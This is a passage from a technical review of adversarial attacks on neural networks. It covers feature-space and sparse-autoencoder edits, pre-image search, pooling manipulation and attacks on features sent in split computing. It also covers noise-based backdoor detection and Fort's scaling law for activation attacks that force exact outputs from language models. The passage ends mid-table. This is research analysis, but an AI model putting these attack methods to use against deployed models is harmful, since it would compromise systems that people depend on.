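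In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley give an example that needs only two concepts. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier that compresses 128 learned features into two dimensions before classifying. In those two dimensions, the directions for 3 and 0 lie on either side of the direction for 5. They added the image that most activates one feature of 3 to the image that most activates one feature of 0, and the network classified the sum as 5 with high confidence. A parallel branch without the two-dimensional layer scored 3 highest, which suggests that the compression caused the change. This is a toy model with an extreme bottleneck, and the input was a constructed image.

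### Editing the entries of a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders can also supply the directions for an edit, without collected examples of each concept. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to vision transformers, using an L1 penalty on the list during training and the L0 norm to choose between trained autoencoders.

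Autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, and the errors alone can change predictions. Stevinson and colleagues passed the activations of a vision transformer through autoencoders that expand 768 numbers to 49,152, without editing anything. Accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly was 99% when they did this at layers 2, 5 and 8, but 86% at layer 11, the closest of these to the output. Accuracy on successful adversarial images rose from 0% to 11% at layer 11. So if the class changes after an experimenter edits an entry near the output, the edit may not be the cause.

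*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this in a ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier. The method encodes the last feature maps, sets one chosen entry to zero, decodes the result and passes it through global average pooling and the head. It then measures changes in the logits, the margin and the predicted class, and compares them with the effects of encoding and decoding without an edit and of zeroing a random entry. The entry is zeroed either at all 49 positions of the 7×7 map or only at the position where it is most active. Pooling divides the effect of a change at a single position by 49. The edits are untargeted because they remove evidence without aiming at a particular class.

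Related work has other aims. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) lists edits of sparse features, including some that improve zero-shot classification (assigning classes without task-specific training), whereas an attack aims to worsen classification. *SALVE* (2025) uses an autoencoder to decide how to change the weights of a ResNet-18, so its edits affect every image and violate the condition that the weights stay fixed.

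A targeted version would be straightforward. If the decoder is linear, the attacker can decode only the change to the list and add it to the original activations, which avoids the rebuilding error. The edit is then a weighted sum of the decoder's directions, as it is for the labelled concepts of Abid and colleagues, so the same penalised search applies. The number of altered entries would be hard to interpret without the length of the list, because a longer list is more likely to include an entry whose direction is close to d. If an entry's direction were d itself, changing that entry alone would be enough for the target class to overtake the current one, even if the entry didn't correspond to anything a person could recognise.

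## Turning a feature change into a change of the image

An attacker who controls only the picture cannot write a change δ into the features. The attacker has to find a pixel change Δx for which

φ(x + Δx) = φ(x) + δ,

and Δx must also be small if nobody is to notice it. An input that produces a given output is called a pre-image of that output, so Roth and colleagues call this a pre-image problem. A sparse δ that works every time when added directly to the features may have no pre-image near the photograph, or none anywhere.

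### Why there may be no such image

Suppose one filter's weights and constant are twice another's. After ReLU and pooling, its feature is twice the other's for every image, so no image can raise one feature without raising the other. Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact multiples, but filters that respond to similar patterns cause a milder form of the same problem.

An invented example with two pixels and two channels shows how. Near the original image, raising pixel 1 by 1 raises channel 1 by 1 and channel 2 by 0.9. Raising pixel 2 by 1 raises channel 2 by 0.1 and leaves channel 1 unchanged. To achieve δ = (1, 0), the attacker must raise pixel 1 by 1 and lower pixel 2 by 9. If neither pixel may change by more than 1, the closest achievable feature change is (0.60, 0.44), which changes both channels by similar amounts instead of changing only channel 1.

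A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 pixel values, while VGG-16 has 512 pooled features. The features respond almost linearly to very small pixel changes, so finding pixel changes that produce a chosen feature change means solving 512 linear equations in 150,528 unknowns. This system has a solution unless the channels' responses to the pixels are linearly dependent. A channel that is inactive at every position makes them dependent, because ReLU generally keeps it at zero under any tiny pixel change.

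Even when the equations have a solution, they don't limit its size. The linear approximation also becomes unreliable for changes as large as an attack needs, such as lowering a feature from 2 to 0.4 in the three-class example.

### Following the gradient back to the pixels

The Jacobian J is the matrix of the rates at which each feature changes with each colour value, so JΔx approximates the feature change that a small Δx produces. The obvious method is to apply the inverse of J, or an approximate inverse, to the desired feature change, and repeat. Roth and colleagues note that this method is known to be unstable. In the two-pixel example, inverting J gives the change of −9.

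They turn instead to a method from robotics, where engineers use it to find the joint angles that bring a robot's hand to a chosen position. It uses the transpose of J and sets Δx = Jᵀδ, so that each colour value changes in proportion to how much it helps to produce δ. After a small step of size ε, the squared distance still to go is approximately

‖δ − εJJᵀδ‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε‖Jᵀδ‖² + ε²‖JJᵀδ‖².

For small ε the middle term outweighs the last one, so the features move closer to the target unless Jᵀδ is zero. (Roth and colleagues assume that JΔx and δ have a positive inner product. When Δx = Jᵀδ, that product is ‖Jᵀδ‖², so the assumption fails only when Jᵀδ is zero.) This can happen with sparse edits. If δ only raises channels that are inactive at every position, Jᵀδ is zero and the gradient gives the attacker no direction in which to change the image.

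The argument shows that the features will move closer to the target, but not that they will reach it. In the two-pixel example with δ = (1, 0), Jᵀδ is also (1, 0), so the first step raises only pixel 1, and channel 2 rises 0.9 times as fast as channel 1. The best step in this direction still leaves 67% of the distance to the target. The gradient points towards lowering pixel 2 only after this step, when the slope is about a twentieth of what it was at the start.

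An ordinary gradient attack never chooses a δ, but it works in much the same way. With cross-entropy loss for the target class t, the gradient with respect to the features is the probability-weighted average of the class weight vectors minus w_t. When the current class s has nearly all the probability, this gradient is close to w_s − w_t = −d. Gradient descent on the features would therefore move them along d, the optimal direction under an L2 budget, and the chain rule turns this into the pixel direction Jᵀd. Roth and colleagues conclude that a gradient attack on the pixels is closely related to solving the pre-image problem for the best feature change. The correspondence weakens once a third class gains much probability, because its weight vector then shifts the average.

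The best feature change in this sense is rarely sparse, and an attacker limited to pixels has little reason to want a sparse one. Suppose the two channels in the example close the gap to the target class at rates of 2 and −2, and neither pixel may change by more than 1. The closest match to the sparse edit (1, 0) closes the gap by 0.32. Following Jᵀd as far as the limits allow raises pixel 1 by 1 and lowers pixel 2 by 1. This changes the features by (1, 0.8), which is further from the sparse edit but closes the gap by 0.4.

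Roth and colleagues also measured how pixel attacks move the features of a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The attack took 20 gradient steps, kept each pixel within 8/255 of its original value, and cut the network's accuracy from 93.8% to 3.9%. It moved the features significantly further than random noise of about the same size did. The feature change from the attack also had a significantly larger inner product with the weight difference d, even though they used whichever pair of classes gave the noise its largest inner product.

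With a linear head, though, every successful attack must make the inner product with d at least as large as the original margin, so most of this result follows from the attack's success. The share of the movement that lies along d would be more informative, but Roth and colleagues do not report it. When they gradually scaled up the pixel change, they also found that the features moved along d at a nearly constant rate over a relevant range, which the attack's success does not imply. On average, the original and adversarial classes had equal scores 43% of the way to the finished adversarial image. The network thus behaves more linearly along an attack's direction than its many layers would suggest, and Roth and colleagues do not explain why.

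### Matching the features of another image

A feature vector taken from a real photograph is certain to have a pre-image, since the photograph itself is one. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took their target features from a guide image. They altered a source image to match those features at a chosen layer, changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. Their main network was Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier that ends in several dense layers.

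Although the objective did not use class labels, matching 100 random pairs at the second-to-last dense layer (4,096 units) made the network assign the guide's class to 95 of the altered images and the source's class to none. On five other networks, between 97% and 100% of the altered images received the guide's class.

For GoogLeNet, one of those networks, Sabour and colleagues examined the output of the global average pooling, so this is their most relevant test for pooled features. They looked up each altered image's three nearest neighbours among real images of the guide's class. In 87% of cases these were the same three images as the guide's own nearest neighbours, and in the rest two of the three were the same.

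The search can remove much more of the distance at some layers than at others. The table gives the average distance remaining between the altered image's features and the guide's, as a share of the starting distance. "Untrained" means random orthonormal weights, which are arranged in mutually perpendicular directions.

| Largest pixel change (of 255) | Second convolutional layer | 4,096-unit dense layer | Same dense layer, untrained |
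|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 32% | 34% |
| 10 | 66% | 12% | 12% |
| 15 | 57% | 7% | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 6% | 5% |
| 25 | 45% | 5% | 5% |

Sabour and colleagues infer from the last column that the effect may come from the architecture and not from what the network has learned. That seems right, but an untrained network may also place all images close together to begin with, and they report only the relative distance. Layer size explains part of the difference between layers, since the second convolutional layer has 186,624 values, more than the image itself. It doesn't explain all of the difference, because the search came closer at a layer with 64,896 values than at one with 43,264.

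To test whether the linear approximation is enough, they also computed J once, at the source image, and searched for the pixel change that would match the guide if the network were exactly linear. The resulting images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance. An attacker therefore has to recompute the gradient as the image changes, and the guarantee for a single small step may not hold for the final result.

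The method failed in some cases. With handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues often had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. After they fine-tuned Caffenet to recognise photographic styles, the search often stopped far from the guide.

These results do not show that a sparse edit has a nearby pre-image. Every test used the complete feature vector of a real photograph as its target, so the target's channel values were ones that occur together in an image. Changing three channels of a photograph's features and holding the other 509 fixed may give a combination that no image produces.

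Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested how much a realistic target matters. They used their simpler search, LOTS (logits optimized targeting system), to match logits on GoogLeNet. They started from eight photographs and four meaningless patterns and aimed each at every other class in turn. The search stopped as soon as the network predicted the target class, and failed if it ran out of steps.

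They compared two kinds of target vector. The first was artificial, with a logit of 100 for the target class and −100 for every other class. The second was the average of the logits from real training images of the target class. They tested both against ordinary softmax and against Openmax, a replacement for softmax that compares an image's logits with each class's average and can classify the image as "unknown".

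| Final layer | Artificial target | Average of real images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.0–100% | 95.0–100% |
| Openmax | 64.5–91.0% | 94.7–100% |

The ranges cover the twelve starting images. With softmax, the artificial target worked slightly better, although no photograph is likely to produce such logits. The search only had to start in the direction of that target and could stop at the boundary. Openmax also checks whether the logits resemble those of the class, and with it the realistic target worked clearly better. An impossible δ can therefore still be a useful direction for a pixel attack, provided that no later step tests whether the features look normal. The attack had no fixed pixel limit, but the altered photographs had an average similarity of at least 0.988 to the originals, on a perceptual scale where 1 means identical.

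Feature matching is harder when the attacker does not have the network under attack. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues introduced the Activation Attack for this case in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019). The attack takes ten gradient steps to reduce the distance between the source image's features and a target image's features, changing each colour value by at most 0.07 of the brightness range, or about 18 out of 255. For each source image, they picked a target class at random and, from a small library of that class's images, used the one whose features were furthest from the source's.

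They computed the change on one network and tested it on another, ResNet-50. The table compares the attack at the best layer they found with the strongest of three attacks that use the class scores.

| Images | Network and layer used | Target class: feature matching / best other attack | Any wrong class: feature matching / best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121, layer 21 | 75.13% / 42.53% | 91.49% / 84.12% |
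| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, layer 6 | 55.64% / 37.72% | 80.81% / 76.19% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121, layer 7 | 2.57% / 2.25% | 80.58% / 47.75% |

On ImageNet, the attack disrupted the prediction far more often than the attacks it was compared with, but almost never produced the target class. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the two networks arranging the 1,000 classes differently. Their figures suggest that the attack also usually missed the target class on DenseNet-121, the network it was computed on. Of the attempts that reached the target class on DenseNet-121, 8.63% also reached it on ResNet-50. Since only 2.57% of all attempts succeeded on ResNet-50, at most 30% could have succeeded on DenseNet-121. Layer 7 is early in that network, and ten steps towards the furthest available image probably left much of the distance uncovered, as the results of Sabour and colleagues for an early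 layer suggest.

For CIFAR-10, the best layer was late in DenseNet-121 and in the middle of VGG-19, but for ImageNet it was early. Good layers tended to separate the classes well, although Inkawhich and colleagues say that none of their explanations is conclusive.

Later work has confirmed that matching works well on a network the attacker knows. For example, Paniagua and colleagues almost always reached a single target by steering the pooled features. Progress has been slower on ImageNet networks the attacker does not know, where even Gao and colleagues' strongest method rarely reached randomly chosen targets. None of these attacks tried to keep the feature change sparse.

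### Forcing the output of a pooling layer

In *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, Zhao and Li (2020) targeted the pooling layer. They altered images to minimise the squared difference between the layer's output and a chosen output. In some tests, the chosen output came from another class, and they tried to change the image as little as possible. In others, they tried to give visual noise the same pooling output as a real picture.

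They argue that pooling is easier to manipulate than convolution because it discards information. If a convolution with k filters on c input channels preserves the width and height of the maps, the convolution and a 2×2 pooling after it together produce fewer numbers than they receive whenever k is less than 4c. In networks such as VGG and ResNet, k is usually c or 2c, so many different inputs share the same pooling output. A convolution alone produces fewer numbers than it receives only when k is less than c.

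This count treats the inputs to each block as free, but they come from earlier layers. Counting from the pixels gives a different answer for VGG-16, one of the networks that Zhao and Li attacked. An image has 150,528 numbers, and the first pooling layer produces 802,816 from them. The count first falls below the size of the image at the fourth pooling layer, which produces 100,352. Global average pooling produces only 512, so a pooled vector that has one pre-image will normally have a great many. The count does not show whether any of them is close to a particular photograph.

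The experiments give the argument limited support. Zhao and Li compared the layers of a small digit classifier with two blocks of convolution, ReLU and pooling, trying to make it classify a 0 as a 3 and noise as a 0. Forcing the pooling outputs worked best, forcing the ReLU outputs barely worked, and forcing the convolution outputs failed. The second pooling layer gave better results than the first. The comparison seems to use a single starting image for each task. Zhao and Li do not report a success rate, because their method puts no firm limit on the pixel change and would eventually succeed almost every time. They judge the attacks by the quality of the images, so their results do not show how often an invisible change can produce a chosen pooling output.

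### Few pixels, many channels

A sparse change to the pixels does not always produce a sparse change in the features. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier by altering as few pixels as possible. Their attack first tries replacing each pixel with each of the eight most extreme colours, then combines the replacements that helped most. Croce and Hein ran the original and altered images through the network and plotted the difference in every unit's output, layer by layer.

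The altered images differed from the originals in 0.21% of their colour values on average, or about two pixels. In the last hidden layer, 19.45% of the units had changed, or about 233 of 1,200. The plots show the changes spreading and growing larger from layer to layer. The true spread may be wider than 19.45%, because with ReLU a unit that is inactive for both images counts as unchanged. Croce and Hein do not say how many units were active.

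Most of the spread comes from convolution. With 3×3 filters, changing one pixel can affect nine positions in every channel of the first layer, and each later layer widens the affected region. This network ends in dense layers, but global average pooling would not restore sparsity. A pooled feature changes if its map changes at any position, unless the changes cancel out. However, averaging dilutes a change at a single position. A sparse pixel attack may therefore alter most of the active channels, many only slightly, so a count of altered channels needs a threshold for how large a change must be to count.

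Image changes that are not restricted to a few pixels also affect many units. Sabour and colleagues measured what share of the units active for either the original or the altered image were active for both.

| Caffenet layer | After forcing a wrong class | After matching another image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional | 70% | 33% |
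| 4,096-unit dense | 39% | 12% |

An attack that only has to cause a misclassification preserves more of the original pattern of active units than one that has to copy another image. But it still switches many units on or off in the later layers, and the overlap between the original and attacked patterns does not reflect changes in the values of units that stay active.

Conversely, a sparse feature change generally requires changing many pixels. To change one of 512 active channels and hold the other 511 fixed, the pixel change has to satisfy 512 conditions at once. In the linear approximation, and barring coincidences, this means altering at least 512 colour values, spread over at least 171 pixels. That is only 0.34% of a 224×224 image, but it assumes that each value may change by any amount. Under a limit such as 10 out of 255, the attacker would have to alter many more pixels and might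 still fail to hold the other channels fixed.

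## Feature attacks and pixel attacks measured against each other

Whether a network seems easier to fool through its features or its pixels can depend on how an experimenter compares the sizes of the two changes, because their norms have no common unit. A change with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224×224 image, moves each value by 0.0026 of the brightness range, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change with the same norm, spread evenly over 512 pooled features, moves each feature by 0.044, which could be large or small relative to the features' usual size.

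### Choosing a common scale

In a hypothetical example, one attack changes every colour value in an image by 0.005, and another attack on the same network adds 0.5 to four of the 512 pooled features. The typical (root-mean-square) value is 0.5 in both the image and the features.

| Yardstick | Pixel attack | Feature attack | Smaller attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1.94 | 1.00 | feature |
| Share of entries changed | 100% | 0.8% | feature |
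| L2 norm relative to that of the signal | 1% | 8.8% | pixel |
| Perturbation power (mean squared change) | 0.000025 | 0.002 | pixel |

The L2 norm and the power also depend on the arbitrary scale of the features. Multiplying all pooled features by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 to compensate raises the L2 norm of the feature attack to 10, so the pixel attack becomes the smaller one by that measure too. The relative size doesn't change under this rescaling, but adding a constant to every feature and correcting for it in the head enlarges the signal, so the same edit looks smaller. As with single channels, dividing each change by the channel's typical spread avoids both problems.

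Attacks can also be compared by how much information about the true class they remove from the features. Rescaling cannot affect this measure, but it is hard to estimate in a large network, and it does not depend on whether the classifier's answers are right. An attack that made a classifier label every robin an owl and every owl a robin would succeed every time but remove no information, because anyone who knew of the swap could recover the true class.

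Kumari and colleagues, who found that later layers of adversarially trained networks are vulnerable, set the limit on their feature attacks by measuring how far pixel attacks moved the same features. This gives a rough way to convert a pixel budget into a feature budget. An attacker who can directly make every feature change that a given pixel budget can produce can do at least as well as the pixel attacker. If an experiment finds features harder to attack than pixels, either the feature attacker had a more restrictive budget or its search was worse.

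### Attacks on features sent between devices

Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023) report that finding in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*. They study split computing, in which a phone runs the first part of a network and sends the features over a wireless link to a server that runs the rest. A compression layer before the split usually reduces the amount of data sent. An attacker who can intercept the link could alter the features on the way.

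Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument uses mutual information, I(A;B), which measures how much information one variable contains about another. Let Y be the true class, X the image and T the features. The features are computed from the image, so they cannot contain more information about the class than the image does, and I(X;Y) ≥ I(T;Y). They define the distortion as I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the information about the class that the image contains and the features lack.

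A pixel attack turns X into X′, which has features T′. A feature attack leaves the image alone and replaces T with T″. The theorem assumes equal distortion in both cases:

I(X′;Y) − I(T′;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(T″;Y).

Altering the image cannot add information about the class either, so I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and therefore I(T′;Y) ≤ I(T″;Y), which means the features keep at least as much information about the class after a feature attack as after a pixel attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that latent features are always more robust than inputs at the same level of information distortion.

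The algebra is correct, but the feature attack's advantage depends mostly on how distortion is defined. Suppose the original image holds 3 bits about the class, the altered image holds 2.5 and its features hold 1.5. The pixel attack has removed 1.5 bits in total, but its distortion is 1 bit because the definition ignores the half bit lost in altering the image. A feature attack with a distortion of 1 bit leaves 2 bits. If both attacks had to remove the same total, they would leave the same amount and the advantage would disappear.

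A separate argument concerns the size of the feature layer. The error in estimating I(T;Y) from n examples has a bound proportional to |T||Y|/√n, where |T| and |Y| are the numbers of distinct values that the features and the class can take. Fewer possible feature values lower this bound, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as more robustness, but too small a layer loses information that the classifier needs. When they apply the bound, they treat a layer with 21.33 times fewer features as having a |T| 21.33 times smaller. But the number of possible values grows exponentially with the number of features, so the bound supports at most the direction of the effect, not its size.

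Zhang and colleagues ran ten untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet validation images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Four attacks use the network's gradients, three use only its class scores, and three use only its predicted label. The networks were VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, each with and without a compression layer. The attacked layers were apparently feature maps with several channels, not globally pooled features.

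The budget ε limited the largest change to any entry in L∞ attacks and the mean squared change in L2 attacks. Zhang and colleagues applied the same ε to pixels, which lie between 0 and 1, and to features, which have no fixed range, and they describe no rescaling. They also did not measure the information distortion that their theorem holds equal across the two kinds of attack. The experiments therefore compare feature and pixel attacks at equal mean squared change or equal largest change, and multiplying the features by a constant could enlarge or reverse the gap in results.

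The same ε also allows very different changes under the two norms. With ε = 0.01, an L∞ attack can change each colour value by up to 2.6 out of 255, while an L2 attack can change a typical value by about 26.

The pixel attacks succeeded more often in every comparison of the networks. The table gives the average gap in success rates.

| Setting | ε | Attacks | Lead of the pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
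| ResNet-152 with a compression layer | 0.01 | all ten | 57.49 points |
| Six networks | 0.003 | PGD, N-Attack, Triangle | 58.33 points |
| Four ways of training a compression layer | 0.05 | Square / Triangle | 79.07 / 87.22 points |
| ResNet-50 without a compression layer, features stored less precisely | 0.05 | Square / Triangle | 55.8 / 0.25 points |

PGD is a gradient attack, N-Attack and Square use the class scores, and Triangle uses only the predicted class. The largest gap in the first row was 88 percentage points, for Triangle, and the largest in the second row was 87.8 points, for a VGG-16 with a compression layer. Zhang and colleagues write these gaps as percentages, but they describe the same 88% both as how much lower the feature attack's success is and as how much higher the pixel attack's is, which is only correct for a difference in percentage points.

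The last row weakens the claim that features are inherently more robust than pixels, because Triangle did almost equally well on both when there was no compression layer. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute most of the robustness to the compression layer. The scale of the features may also differ between compressed and uncompressed layers, which would change the gap between feature and pixel attacks even if compression had no other effect.

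Another of their experiments suggests that search quality matters a great deal. On five random ImageNet classes, they used PGD to change each compressed feature of ResNet-152 by at most 0.01, and accuracy fell from 77.95% to 0.45%. A pixel attack could hardly do better, so at this budget PGD probably contributes almost nothing to the average gap of 57.49 points. The gap must come mainly from attacks that search less effectively. Square, Triangle and a third attack, EVO, had the lowest success on features, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their searching only a small part of the space. Square adds square patches and Triangle works with spatial frequencies. Both methods suit photographs better than compressed features, and an attacker who knows the network has no reason to use them.

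Compressing ResNet-152 to 12 channels at the cut lowered the attacks' success and reduced accuracy only slightly, from 78.31% to 77.47%. Compressing it further to 3 channels, however, generally made the network more vulnerable and lowered accuracy to 70.01%.

The fifth version of the paper, from October 2025, adds Ashdown as a fourth author. It omits the 57% and 88% figures from its abstract and emphasizes that compression reduces task performance. This emphasis fits the evidence better, although both figures remain in the results and the theorem still assumes equal information distortion. The results show that some compressed layers resist several untargeted attacks at a nominally equal budget, but they do not include a targeted or sparse attack.

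### Random noise inside the network

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds random noise to the features without searching for a harmful direction. It adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to every activation after each ReLU. It then runs the network up to 1,000 times with the same image and weights and records how often the network predicts each class.

They describe pixel noise as a constrained special case of feature noise, because changing the image also changes the activations, but only in ways the earlier layers can produce. This agrees with the inclusion argument above and does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, which came from applying the same number to two different scales.

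When the noise is small, the prediction still depends on the image. A ResNet-18 still classified a typical photograph of a horse as "horse" at σ = 0.2, while its prediction for an unusual one shifted towards "bird" or "airplane" at lower noise. Ren and colleagues define an image's escape noise as the smallest σ at which the network keeps its original prediction in at most half of the runs. Images that resemble many others of their class had a high escape noise. Networks trained with more random labels had a lower escape noise on average. This pattern did not appear consistently when the noise was added to the pixels or the weights instead.

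Ren and colleagues prove that the logits consist of one part that depends only on the network and the noise and is proportional to the noise level σ, and another part whose size stays below a fixed limit. As σ grows, the first part determines the prediction, so the distribution of predicted classes becomes the same for every image. For ordinary networks, this distribution was fairly broad.

Backdoored networks behaved differently. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a few training images that carry a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern, and the label of a target class. The trained network then assigns any image with the trigger to that class. Ren and colleagues found that under large activation noise, backdoored networks predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs, even though no image carried the trigger. They found this with five kinds of backdoor and three combinations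 of network and dataset. Large pixel noise also made the predictions independent of the image, but did not concentrate them on the target class. The effect of activation noise was weaker in a vision transformer, whose predictions spread out again as the noise increased further.

Whoever adds the noise cannot choose the class, because the person who poisoned the training data already chose it. This is therefore not a targeted attack in the usual sense.

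Ren and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time. In ordinary ResNet-18 networks, noise in an early layer concentrated the predictions on a few classes, while noise in a later layer spread them more widely. They interpret the wider spread as greater sensitivity in deeper layers. Spread is a poor measure of sensitivity, though, because a network that predicts the same class for every image has failed as completely as one that predicts at random. The amount of noise needed to change a prediction would be a better measure, but it would again require comparable scales across layers.

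In backdoored networks, the predictions stayed concentrated on the target class whichever layer received the noise. When the noise is added to pooled features and only a linear head follows, however, very large noise can send at most half of the runs to any one class. If a noise vector gives a class the highest score, reversing all its signs gives that class the lowest score, and both vectors are equally likely. The share can exceed half only if the noise passes through another ReLU, which breaks this symmetry by removing the negative values.

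Random noise is also a poor guide to how small a deliberate change can be. When a linear head takes 512 features, a random change to them typically moves the margin about 23 times less than the best change with the same L2 norm. In Zhang and colleagues' test on five classes, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the network with 20.78% accuracy, while much smaller PGD changes left it with far less. An outlier detector flagged all the noisy features, 8.65% of the unaltered ones and 0.07% of those altered by PGD.

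### How many values the attacker must control

A sparse attack limits how many values the attacker controls. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) varies this number in attacks on language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each input token becomes a vector of activations. Fort changed the vectors of the first few tokens, just after the layer that creates them, and tried to make the model produce an exact, randomly chosen string of tokens. These attacks are targeted, and their goal is much more demanding than making a classifier choose a single class.

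The longest string that the attacker could force in half of the attempts followed the formula

t = κfa/n,

where a is the number of input tokens under the attacker's control, f is the fraction of each vector that the attacker may change, and n is the number of different texts on which the same change must work, each with its own target string. The constant κ depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B, with vectors of 2,048 numbers, κ was about 128. Control of one token's vector was thus enough to dictate about 128 output tokens.

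Varying f, the fraction of dimensions the attacker controls, comes closest to a sparse attack. Fort picked an eighth, a quarter or half of the dimensions at random and let the attacker change only those. The results lay on the same line as those for varying a and n, so halving the number of controlled dimensions had the same effect as halving the number of tokens. He set no limit on the size of the changes.

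To compare models, Fort calculated how many bits the attacker must control for each bit of output, counting every activation as 16 bits. The figure was between 15 and 25 for the five Pythia models. He takes this as evidence that vulnerability comes from having many more input dimensions than output dimensions. Dimensions cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 both have vectors of 2,048 numbers, but κ was 43 for one and 78 for the other.

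In Fort's comparison of activation attacks with ordinary text attacks, which attack is stronger depends on whether strength is measured per token or per bit. In the smallest Pythia model, controlling one token's activations determined about 24 output tokens, while the text attack had to replace about eight input tokens for each output token. The activation attack was therefore about 200 times stronger per token. But it was weaker per bit, needing about 22 controlled bits for each output bit, compared with 8 for the text attack.

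Choosing one of an image classifier's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. At 15 to 25 controlled bits per output bit, the law would predict that an attacker needs roughly 9 to 16 pooled features of 16 bits each. This assumes that the head responds to its inputs about as richly as a language model does, and that the attacker can make large changes in both directions. The second assumption fails because pooled features cannot go below zero. The estimate also assumes randomly chosen features, whereas a sparse attacker picks the best ones and may need only one.

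The part of Fort's law about several inputs fails for a linear head because the same δ shifts every image's logits by the same amounts. One δ can therefore make the head assign one image to class P and another to class Q only if the first image's logit margin for P over Q is at least as large as the second's. Barring ties, the opposite assignment is then impossible however many channels the attacker controls, and with five images and five different target classes, at most one of the 120 possible pairings can work. Fort's law could apply to image classifiers only if the layers after the cut are non-linear enough for the same change to affect different images differently.

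### Few channels compared with few pixels

SparseFool, an attack by Modas and colleagues, shows roughly how sparse a pixel attack can be. It moves one colour value at a time towards a flat approximation of the decision boundary, and often has to repeat this because the real boundary is curved. The table compares its untargeted results on ImageNet with those of setting a similar number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255.

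| Network | Pixels changed (median) | Success | Success of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.18% | 100% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23% | 100% | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.29% | 100% | 14.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.14% | 100% | 9.6% |

An attack on a single channel changes one of 512 pooled features, while SparseFool on VGG-16 changes about 90 pixels of a 224×224 image, or up to 270 colour values. The two attacks look similarly sparse only as percentages, at 0.2% of the features and 0.18% of the pixels. The possible size of each change also differs, because a colour value cannot leave the brightness range, whereas a pooled feature has no natural maximum.

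Few-pixel attacks do not always need extreme colours. On 100 images and ResNet-101, limiting each colour change to about 25 out of 255 hardly increased the number of pixels that SparseFool had to alter, and it still succeeded every time. The changed pixels can still be visible, especially when there are many of them. They also depend strongly on the network, as an image altered to fool one of three ImageNet networks fooled another in only 8.2% to 28.2% of cases. Adversarial training with L∞ changes protected a ResNet-18 for small photographs only modestly, raising the median share of altered pixels from 1.27% to 2.44%.

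Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker choose what to count. Their attack, ATOS, minimises cross-entropy for a target class plus two penalties, one on the number of altered groups and one on the largest change. Each group adds

1 − exp(−s/2σ²)

to the first penalty, where s is the sum of the squared changes in the group. This is a smoothed count like the one in *σ-zero*, but it counts groups instead of single entries. A group can be a single colour value, a pixel with its three colours, or a square window that overlaps its neighbours. Overlapping windows favour changes in one connected region, because scattered changes would activate more groups. The attack starts with a large σ, for which the penalty is convex, and reduces it in stages.

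The choice of group affects which attack looks best. Heshmati and colleagues found that attacks penalising single colour values altered fewer values, while attacks penalising whole pixels altered fewer pixels. An attacker could apply the same idea to feature maps by treating each channel's entire map as a group. The number of altered groups would then limit how many pooled features could change.

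Heshmati and colleagues report that their method, ATOS, reaches 100% success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in tests that include untargeted attacks and attacks targeting the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This rate is partly a result of the method's design, since ATOS gives the cross-entropy more weight and starts again whenever it misses the target. The number of altered pixels is therefore more informative. ATOS counts them after rounding the finished image to the 256 brightness levels, which turns very small changes into exact zeros. Pooled features can't be rounded this way because they have no such levels.

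There is less evidence on edits to a few channels. The filter additions of Tariq and colleagues and the single-feature corrections of Wong and colleagues both target a specified class, but neither study measures how targeted success on correctly classified images depends on the number and size of the changes.

### Access and visibility

An attacker who changes pixels needs only to supply the image, though the strongest methods also use the network's gradients. Changing features requires access to the link that carries them or the memory that stores them, but the attacker does not have to find an image that produces the altered features. The image is unchanged, so only a test of the features could reveal the attack. Without such a test, an attacker on a wireless link has no reason to keep the change small.

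| Change | Access needed | Visibility | Constraints | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, slightly | The image, plus the network's gradients or answers | Hard to see if small enough | Brightness range and a limit on size | Untargeted: more successful than feature changes at equal ε (Zhang and colleagues). Targeted: almost always successful on a known ResNet-50 (Paniagua and colleagues) |
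| A few pixels | The image and usually the gradients | Often visible as the number grows | Brightness range and the number of pixels | Untargeted: 100% with 0.14–0.29% of pixels (Modas and colleagues). Targeted: 100%, with restarts (Heshmati and colleagues) |
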